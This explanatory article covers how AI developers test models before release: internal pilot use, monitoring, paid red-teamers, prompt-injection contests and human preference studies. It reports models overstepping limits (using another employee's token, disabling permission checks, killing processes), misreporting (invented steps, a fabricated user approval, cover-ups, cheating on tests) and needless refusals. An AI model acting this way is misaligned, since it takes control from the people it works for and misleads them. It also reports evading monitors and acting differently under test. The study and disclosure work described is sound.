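- Several tests concerned concealment. They measured how well the model could evade safeguards, how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down, and whether it was hiding dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly.
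- The team replayed a week of real prompts from employees' coding sessions and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training.
- Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one case it revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of acting on it. The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals at odds with what Anthropic intended, but did find some worrying traits. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing steps or submitting proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and employees got access on 24 February.

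In the weeks that followed, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Broadly, the model took reckless shortcuts to finish tasks that employees had given it. It got around restrictions, used access that nobody had meant to give it, exposed internal material or disrupted other employees' work. In rare cases it then tried to hide what it had done. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved versions before the final one. Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour test did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use".

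It gives three reasons. The automated auditor has difficulty faking very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many transcripts to see them. Only a few people could use the model, which limited the variety of situations it encountered. The testers also had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

More time and better simulations would help with the rest, but the conflict over access is hard to resolve. If a model might damage a company's systems, as few people as possible should have access to it. But a small group may never run into the broken permission setting that prompts the model to misbehave. In that case, $p$ in the detection formula is zero, however attentive the testers are.

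Replaying employees' old prompts is a partial solution, because it tests the model on many kinds of work without giving it access to employees' machines. But a recording can't respond to what the new model does, so testers have to recreate the original working environment or stop after a few steps. A company can also give the model access in stages and watch for problems, but then it accepts some of the risk that early testing was supposed to remove.

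There had been some warning during training, when the model occasionally cheated in loosely similar ways and tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of all episodes. Anthropic was concerned about the cheating but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work. For future models, the company plans to rehearse the 24-hour test on an earlier snapshot and run more evaluations inside the tools employees use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review before internal deployment, so this review appears to have become routine.

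### What the monitoring measured

Once employees had access, an automated system scanned records of their use of the model. Anthropic gives these limits for how often it flagged several kinds of behaviour, mostly in the earlier versions:

| Behaviour | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a user's task | Less than 0.01% |
| Starting other AI agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% |
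| Clear dishonesty | Less than 0.0002% |
| Transferring data without authorisation | Less than 0.0002% |

Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, and the system found none by the final version.

A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds of them. If each session had 200 completions, for example, a behaviour that occurred in one completion in 10,000 could affect up to one session in 50. The rates also leave out anything the monitoring system missed.

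Rates this low partly explain why a day of testing was not enough. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and 1.5 million for one that occurs once in 500,000. They would need more if the tests provoked the behaviour less often than real work does, or if some cases went unnoticed.

Employees themselves reported problems that a monitor checking for broken rules would mostly have missed. They complained that the model's technical writing was so full of jargon that even experts could struggle to follow it, a problem that anyone who reads its writing all day will notice. They also reported that it refused some research tasks needlessly and referred to requests nobody had made. These problems had largely improved by the final version.

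Outside partners also tried the model on a small scale and reported no serious incidents. Such incidents were so rare that this is only weak evidence that the versions they used were safe.

The employees' use led Anthropic to adjust the model's training several times with these behaviours in mind. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but Anthropic did not see the same kinds of severe misbehaviour or attempted deception from it.

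### From an anecdote to a measurement

Anthropic had already seen a milder version of this recklessness in Opus 4.6. Late in the model's training, the company gave several snapshots to a growing number of employees and asked them to report surprising behaviour. Anthropic says they supplied hundreds of observations. In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change, but the model was not logged in to the service that hosted the code. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it found and used another employee's access token. In another case, a process the model had started appeared to be broken, and the model shut down all of the user's processes on that system.

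To find out whether employees were missing anything worse, Anthropic had an older model, Opus 4.5, check about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. It found more incidents of the same kinds but nothing more concerning. Employees had apparently noticed the main problem by themselves, at least in coding, though an older model may miss some of what a newer one does.

Anecdotes like these couldn't show whether Opus 4.6 was more reckless than Opus 4.5 or whether employees were using it more, so Anthropic built new evaluations. One contained more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, in which Opus 4.5 graded each model from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including whether it followed instructions and avoided destructive actions. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on most of these qualities, though it worked a little less efficiently.

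In another evaluation, the models worked by clicking through programs on a screen. The researchers made the intended task impossible but left an obviously improper shortcut, such as login details that the model had no permission to use. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take that shortcut, but more likely than earlier models to find some other way around the obstacle without asking. For example, when asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it did such things even when its system prompt discouraged them.

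The measurements refined the employees' finding. Opus 4.6 was generally more careful than its predecessor when coding, and extra instructions could improve it further, so Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the problem. In on-screen work the model was more over-eager, and instructions did not help. An older test with impossible coding tasks showed the same pattern as the coding measurements. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of the tasks, compared with 55% for Opus 4.5, and a prompt discouraging cheating reduced the rates to 23% and 35%, respectively. These figures do not estimate how common the problem is in ordinary use, because users rarely give a model deliberately impossible tasks.

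A measurement is also harder to dismiss than a hunch. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had only a hunch to set against good test results for a GPT-4o update. Developers can also repeat the same test on the next model. When Anthropic ran the coding scenarios on Mythos Preview, the model did better than Opus 4.6 on all six qualities. But the clearest theme in employees' feedback on the final version was still that it persisted with tasks when it should have waited for a person.

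Both results can be true because employees gave Mythos Preview harder work, with more freedom and less supervision than earlier models had received, so it had more opportunities to go too far. Anthropic compares this to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. An evaluation that gives every model the same tasks leaves this effect out. Employees' complaints reflect it, but developers can't tell from them whether the model changed or people used it differently.

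### Pilot use of later models

Anthropic continues to find similar behaviour when its staff use new models. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring caught the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In one instance, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving that approval. In less than 0.001% of completions, the model planned to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Claude Code's own safeguards blocked several of the reported attempts.

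Anthropic thinks that Fable 5.1 probably gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did, but that it may be more likely to distort what users want when it instructs other agents. It adds that changes to its safeguards and instructions might account for the apparent increase in distortion. Pilot use generally has this problem, because employees try the models at different times, such as spring and autumn, and their tools, tasks and habits change in between. An A/B test avoids this by giving both models to similar users at the same time.

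A developer that keeps full transcripts from staff use can search them to check whether a newly discovered fault is really new. An outside partner made a similar check after it caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the sealed test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its engineers used the model before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and testers found that it communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. That would be an improvement on the jargon employees had complained about in the spring. But companies choose flattering observations for launch announcements, so these reports are weaker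 evidence than the complaints were.

### Models that recognise a test

In planned tests, a model may also realise it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that ordinary work largely avoids. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their written reasoning, but they can also have it without writing it down. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests.

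The problem appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) collects more recent figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An AI judge used evidence from inside the model to rate each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's suspicion of being tested was connected to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it includes transcripts in which the model merely considered the possibility of a test.

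These percentages don't show how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which matters most to someone relying on the tests. If the model behaved well mainly because it expected a test, the results would make it look safer than it is. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect for Mythos 5.2. It had earlier reported a moderate effect for Opus 4.6, mainly on how willing the model was to cooperate with misuse.

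Researchers can estimate how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing the internal signs of that suspicion and repeating the test, as Anthropic did in the 24-hour test of Mythos Preview. This depends on finding the right signs, and suppressing them may disturb other parts of the model's thinking. Pilot use is a simpler check. When an employee needs real software repaired, the task is not a test, although the model might still suspect that it is. The main drawback is that the model can damage software the company uses.

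### What employees are well and badly placed to find

Employees' biggest advantage is finding faults while the developer can still change the training. They can also use versions that would be dangerous to release widely, and the company can keep full records of what the model did for them. Their reports can lead to quick action. For example, OpenAI measured its models' habit of using the word "goblin" soon after one researcher suggested adding the word to a check.

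Staff also know how the model is supposed to behave. When Opus 4.6 completed a task with somebody else's access token, an employee who understood the company's systems could see that this was wrong, whereas an outside customer might have been pleased with the result.

However, people who build AI models tend to have similar educations and do similar work, much of it programming. They are likely to find the faults that matter to programmers, which partly explains why so many of the incidents above involve code, permissions and servers. They are less likely to notice problems in how the model responds to a frightened patient or a teenager who wants help with an essay. Employees may also get used to a model's habits, or know how to phrase a request so that a problem never appears.

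Employees can miss problems even in their own field. Anthropic's staff, for example, tested the 100-word limit in Claude Code for weeks and found nothing wrong with it. Hiring a wider range of employees would help, but a company can't employ people from every profession and culture that uses its model.

Employees also work for a company that wants to release the model. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which would have triggered stricter safety requirements. The model had passed most of the relevant benchmark thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None thought it could do the job with the supporting software available then or soon, though some thought it could with powerful enough software. The employees knew the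 work better than any outsider and may well have been right, but they were judging their employer's product, and their answer made it easier to release.

The company also chooses which findings to publish. As an experiment, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of its alignment assessment of Fable 5.1 with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate, but noted that it did not separately describe two other concerning observations and left out some known gaps in the tests. Anthropic answered that both observations came from outside partners and that it needed permission to describe them. An AI reviewer made by the same company is hardly independent, though this one did raise objections, which Anthropic published.

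The system cards include many unflattering findings, so commercial interest doesn't suppress everything. Outsiders still can't tell what a company has failed to notice, which is a harder problem. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

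Later that month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the monitoring misses incidents, the rates in Anthropic's system cards are too low, and outsiders can't work out by how much.

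## Paid testers asked to attack the model

Companies also pay outsiders to attack their models. They may hire crowdworkers for short tasks through online job platforms, recruit specialists, or offer prizes to anyone who succeeds. Outsiders have less reason than employees to want the model released, and they can bring knowledge and habits that employees lack. The developer usually still decides which version they attack and what counts as a success.

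### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made on Anthropic's early models. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each message, they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

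Anthropic assigned the workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. The models were of four types, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters.

| Model type | How it produced answers | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation showed it how to act as an assistant | The baseline |
| Prompted | Fourteen examples showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
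| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and a scoring model picked the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, though often because it was evasive |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewarded the prompted model for answers that the scoring model liked | Harder to attack at larger sizes, by one of two measures |

The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. Only the other measure, a harmlessness score, improved with size. That score came from the same kind of scoring model used to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The scoring model had learned from the workers' choices between answers, so the score does reflect human judgement. But an assistant trained to raise a score may improve more on that score than people would notice, so the result for larger models is weaker than it first looks.

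The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. To check these ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, half on the largest prompted model and half on the largest one trained with reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.32 for the attacker and reviewers together on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. A small difference between two models' success rates could therefore be due to who judged the attacks.

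The crowd was also less varied than its size suggests, since about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, though their training data had included code, and Anthropic's staff informally found a successful type of attack that isn't in the published data. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether some workers could judge the models' answers. For example, someone who asks for bomb-making instructions needs to know a good deal about explosives to tell whether the reply is dangerous or nonsense.

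### Meta's count of violations per hour

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes attacks by more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. The group included specialists in subjects such as election fraud and civil rights. They attacked new versions of the model over several months, and Meta tracked how many prompts per person per hour got an answer that broke its rules. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, or from about one violation every half hour to less than one every two hours.

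Unlike an attack success rate, this measure accounts for effort. If fifty hasty prompts and one careful prompt each take an hour, they count as the same amount of work. A fall in the figure is hard to explain, however.

The hourly figure is the number of attempts per hour times the share that succeed. Suppose testers start by making 18 attempts an hour and 10% succeed. If the model became safer and only 2.5% succeeded, the figure would fall from 1.8 to 0.45. It would fall by the same amount if the model stayed the same but tired testers made only 4.5 attempts an hour. Recording the attempts would distinguish these two cases, unless the tired testers' attempts also got worse.

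It is harder to detect when testers' tactics have gone stale. Meta used data from each exercise in later training, so testers who stuck to their old methods would have succeeded less often even if other methods still worked. A developer can check for this by bringing in new testers with different methods. It can also give its existing testers the old and new versions at random, without saying which is which. If they do worse than before on the old version too, the testers have changed. If they do worse only on the new version, training has helped, at least against the methods they know.

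Meta also tested each new version on the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and on average the model rejected 90% of them. This result is reassuring about the old prompts but is weaker evidence about new ones, again because the exercises supplied training data. Companies still use this kind of regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes tests against attacks found in previous testing periods, followed by new rounds of automated attacks.

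All of this Llama 2 testing targeted answers in English. Microsoft's red team later left open whether safety training carries over to languages with less training text. In Meta's report on its next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), testers found that prompts in such languages could produce violating answers because the model had too little safety training in them. Meta used expert sessions like these to broaden its automated benchmarks.

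### How OpenAI hires outside experts

A crowd of testers finds only the problems its members happen to test for, so for specialised dangers a developer needs to choose its testers. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI recruits individuals, academic groups or specialist firms based on the risks it has prioritised. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, location, education and age, and testers can suggest other areas to test once they have started.

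The company then chooses a version of the model, and each choice has a cost.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without protections | What abilities are emerging | Often awkward to use, and unlike the product in its safety |
| Before release, with some protections | Whether the model refuses when it should | Still unlike the finished product |
| Before release, with protections in the model and around it | Whether the protections work together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that the public version will have |
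| After release | How the complete product resists attack | Users already have it |

Testers get a description of the model and its safeguards. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often lets them explore freely. A more structured campaign specifies the subject and the kind of attacker to imagine. Testers with API access can send many prompts automatically, while those using the ordinary product see what users will see.

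The report form usually asks for:

- the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation
- the type of problem
- a risk level, such as low, medium or high
- the tester's reasons for choosing that level

The reasons are useful because people often disagree about harm, as Anthropic's reviewers did. They also help OpenAI deal with findings that its policies don't cover. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes began imitating the user's voice without being asked. This could help a fraudster, but it would also unsettle an ordinary user. OpenAI built protections and an automated evaluation in response.

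For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the ones testers wrote. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system had refused or rewritten the prompts that broke policy.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The work is expensive, and its findings can go out of date when the model changes. A tester's discovery could help criminals if it leaked. Experts with research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage from early access. As models improve, testers need to know more to recognise a dangerous answer, and they may need more time to get one.

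Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is partly true, but the company still interprets the experts' reports. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one involved work its policy allowed. Six produced no working exploit. The other four did, but Fable 5.1 had not produced any of those exploits alone. By Meta's measure, the firm found 0.15 breaks an hour if every candidate counts, 0.05 if only working exploits count, and zero if the model must produce the exploit unaided. Anthropic's reading may well be right, and publishing the details rather than only a count lets outsiders judge it.

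### Paying by task, by time or by result

Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk, which supplied most of its crowdworkers. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least California's hourly minimum wage of $15. But they earned more by working faster, and some reused a single template with a few words changed, which produced more attacks but little more information.

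Paying testers by the hour removes the reason to rush. Professionals who had managed the safety of content moderators recommended it to Anthropic, partly because quotas add stress to work that is already upsetting. Anthropic paid its reviewers at least $20 an hour. But a tester who tries hard earns no more than one who makes little effort, so the developer has to choose good testers or check their work.

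Prizes reward persistence and skill. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with a $171,800 prize pool on the website of the testing company Gray Swan. The contest rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a model. A prize for the total encourages people to repeat a method that works, so organisers also need something like the first-break prize to encourage variety. Someone who spends a week on a difficult model may earn nothing, which makes easier models more attractive unless the prizes account for difficulty.

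The contest paid less than $2.80 in prizes per successful attack, or about ten cents per attempt, while Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack whether it worked or not. Neither figure includes engineers and computing, which Ganguli and colleagues thought would raise Anthropic's total at least tenfold. The tasks and models also differed, so these figures can't show which way of paying gives better value. Finding out would take an experiment in which similar testers attacked the same model under different pay.

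### Two prize competitions

The Gray Swan contest ran for a month in spring 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing private records. A second contest, held late that year, tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

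| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Results across models | Attackers broke every model on every behaviour they targeted | Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |

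In the second contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Developers have since replaced both models. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. A reader who compares the success rate for submissions in one contest with the rate for attempts in another could wrongly conclude that a model had become four times safer.

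Attackers in the contest could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that criminals would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted message. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded more often with the same information.

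Comparisons between models are more convincing. Participants did not know the models' names, and most models faced about 130 to 160 attackers. Success rates also stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated, so the order of the models was fairly stable. The models did not change during the contest, which may explain why old tactics kept working, whereas tactics could have become less effective between Meta's rounds.

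A few skilled people still had a large influence. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of these groups each came entirely from one person. Without those four people, some models would have looked safer. Timing can also affect results. The organisers of the spring contest warn that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because they added the model late, presumably when participants had already learned what worked.

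Judging nearly two million attempts by hand would be impractical. In the spring contest, automated judges made the first decision and experts from the British and American government institutes reviewed appeals. In the later contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also graded the agent's reply.

Gray Swan has since repeated the hidden-instruction contest five times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, which pays outsiders for faults they find in a product. The bounty covers agents as companies release them, so it should give a better idea of what complete products can withstand.

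### Turning winning attacks into a benchmark

The organisers of such contests can save successful attacks and try them on other models. After the spring contest, they used a stricter automated judge to filter out weaker attacks, then chose up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. These 4,700 attacks became a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The 19 models they tested failed on between 20% and 60% of behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours when given ten. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark private because a developer with access to the attacks could train a model to resist those particular attacks.

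Dziemian and colleagues built a similar set of 2,679 attacks. Attacks that had broken strong models worked most often on other models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

A benchmark of this kind puts the models from the contest at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are equally robust, and a given attack has a 5% chance of working on each. Participants try 1,000 attacks on the first model and find 50 that work. If the organisers then send those 50 to both models, the first may fail on nearly all of them, while the second will fail on only two or three. The first model looks far worse because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked on it. Participants widen the gap by adapting their attacks to the model they are testing. In practice,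 the gap is narrowed by the fact that many attacks work on several models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro as substantially more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It failed on 16% of the saved attacks, compared with 45% for the older model. It probably is more robust, but some of the difference may be because only Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the contest, so nobody had designed attacks for Gemini 3 Pro.

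Anthropic gives this asymmetry as its reason for reporting scores only for models that were not targets in the contests. On a later version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks that work on many models, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Anthropic's safeguards passed 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this seems to have made little difference to the result because the older model was about equally resistant.

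Excluding targeted models makes the comparison fairer, but not entirely fair. In the spring contest, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so a new model may be vulnerable to attacks on its predecessor. But participating developers may also have an advantage, because Gray Swan gave them the attacks on their own models to help them improve. A developer that trains on these attacks could score better on related ones in the benchmark without resisting new ones any better. New contests partly correct these biases because their attackers can adapt to the current models.

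### Effects on the testers

Paid testers may spend their days requesting and reading descriptions of violence or abuse. In its 2022 study, Anthropic warned workers about the content, let them choose their topics and encouraged breaks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and some said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and people who found the work distressing may have left or not replied.

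Researchers have studied red-teamers less thoroughly than content moderators, who decide whether to remove disturbing posts. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators at international contractors, plus a smaller group of American moderators. In each group, about 26% had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had symptoms suggesting depression. The American moderators were about eight times as likely as data labellers and technical support workers to have a current mood disorder, but that part of the study included only 45 people, so the ratio is very uncertain. Moderators with a lower opinion of their workplace's culture tended to be more depressed, so employers may be able to reduce the harm even if they can't remove the content.

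Moderators often see graphic images and videos, so these rates may be too high for people who attack text models. But red-teamers have to cause the harmful output themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) notes that this can mean playing a white supremacist in conversation with a model. Interviews in *AURA* (2024) suggest that some testers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at getting harmful answers. One tester found it easier to use a prepared list of prompts because somebody else had thought of them. Such a list protects the tester but is unlikely to uncover anything its writer had not considered.

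People who test a model for stereotypes about their own group may notice biases that others miss, but the work can distress them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of less prestigious universities in South Korea to draw out stereotypes about people like them. The participants used their experience of discrimination to find biases that outsiders might overlook. The work caused stress and negative thoughts about their group, but it also gave them a sense of agency. The researchers had excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, so a project without such screening might do more harm.

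Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to reduce the time testers spend on undesirable content. But *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how automating routine labelling in crowd work tends to leave people with more of the complex and disturbing tasks. Both could be true if fewer people do such work but each sees more of the worst content.

Developers' published standards are fairly general. Ahmad and colleagues call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent crucial. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working practices, and that its contracts include wellness standards for crowdworkers. The statement includes no pay rates or limits on daily exposure. Contest participants and volunteers may have even less protection. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that they get only the support the organisers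 are willing to provide.

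## Paid participants who converse with the model and rate it

Other paid testers talk to the model about ordinary subjects instead of attacking it, then judge its answers. A developer can use these testers to look for faults such as mistakes, unclear explanations or an irritating tone.

In these studies, researchers recruit people, usually through an online platform such as Prolific, to converse with one or more models and then either score the answers or choose between two of them. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject they chose and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

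Scores are hard to compare because one person's 60 may be another's 80. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem and may be more accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three deliberately different levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two answers, about 67% of their judgements matched the intended order, compared with 54% when they scored answers against a checklist. Choosing also took less than half the time. But a checklist shows a trainer which part of an answer was weak.

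### What a win rate of 54% shows

Suppose raters compare a new model with the old one 1,000 times and prefer the new one 540 times. Its win rate is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.54 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.54 \pm 0.031$$

or 50.9% to 57.1%. The square root is the standard error. The whole interval lies above 50%, so raters probably do prefer the new model, though perhaps only barely. If it had won 54 comparisons out of 100, the interval would run from 44% to 64%, and the old model might well be the better one.

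The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. They won't be if 100 people make ten comparisons each, because someone who likes short answers will tend to keep choosing the same model. If the correlation between two choices by the same person is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(10-1)\times 0.1=1.9$. The interval widens to 49.7% to 58.3%, which includes 50%. Hiring 1,000 people for one comparison each avoids this, but recruiting and instructing them costs more.

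A developer needs about 1,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%. Even a small company can afford that many, whereas an A/B test may need hundreds of thousands of ratings. Every paid rater sees both models and gives a judgement.

The win rate does not measure how much better the winner is. A model could be slightly clearer in 540 of 1,000 comparisons and give dangerous medical advice in five of the others, and its win rate would still be 54%. Someone has to read the comparisons it lost to find the dangerous advice.

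### The honesty study of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a study in which crowdworkers chatted with Claude models and tried to get them to say something false. Raters then compared each model's response with one from Opus 4.5 and picked the more honest of the two. Opus 4.6 had the highest win rate when it used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

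Anthropic allowed up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning in this study but only 16,000 in its other honesty tests. It warned that the difference "may confound direct comparisons" with other models given the same amount of reasoning. A model allowed four times as much reasoning may score better because it can check its facts more, not because it was trained better.

It is unclear how much the larger budget helped. In Anthropic's tests with factual questions, extended thinking consistently improved results. But when Anthropic also set the model to put more effort into each question, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score for right answers minus wrong ones fell. Running the human study on Opus 4.6 with both budgets would show how much of its lead came from the budget.

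The study also depends on raters recognising false statements, which they may not do on an unfamiliar subject. Anthropic's automated honesty tests avoid this by using questions with known answers. One test asked the model directly whether an invented concept existed, and then asked how people typically apply it. A model that denies the concept exists in one answer and explains its uses in the other is going along with the user. Both Opus models scored above 96%, so this test can no longer distinguish between them. The human study can still find falsehoods that nobody thought to write a question about.

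### What raters reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises research that found people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Raters who do this could distort an honesty study in particular, since an honest model sometimes has to admit that it doesn't know.

Raters may also favour sycophancy, which is pleasing users at the expense of truth or their interests. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

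In a newer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants then said which version they would most want to keep talking to, and why. The affirming version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

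Not every study finds this preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the sycophantic answer only about 50% of the time, while AI models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. People's choices may have differed between the two studies partly because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were talking about their own lives.

The evidence that people prefer longer answers is more consistent, but the effect is fairly small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were on average only about three words longer than the ones they rejected. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which an AI annotator following the principle that longer is better matched about 57% of people's choices, both in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models.

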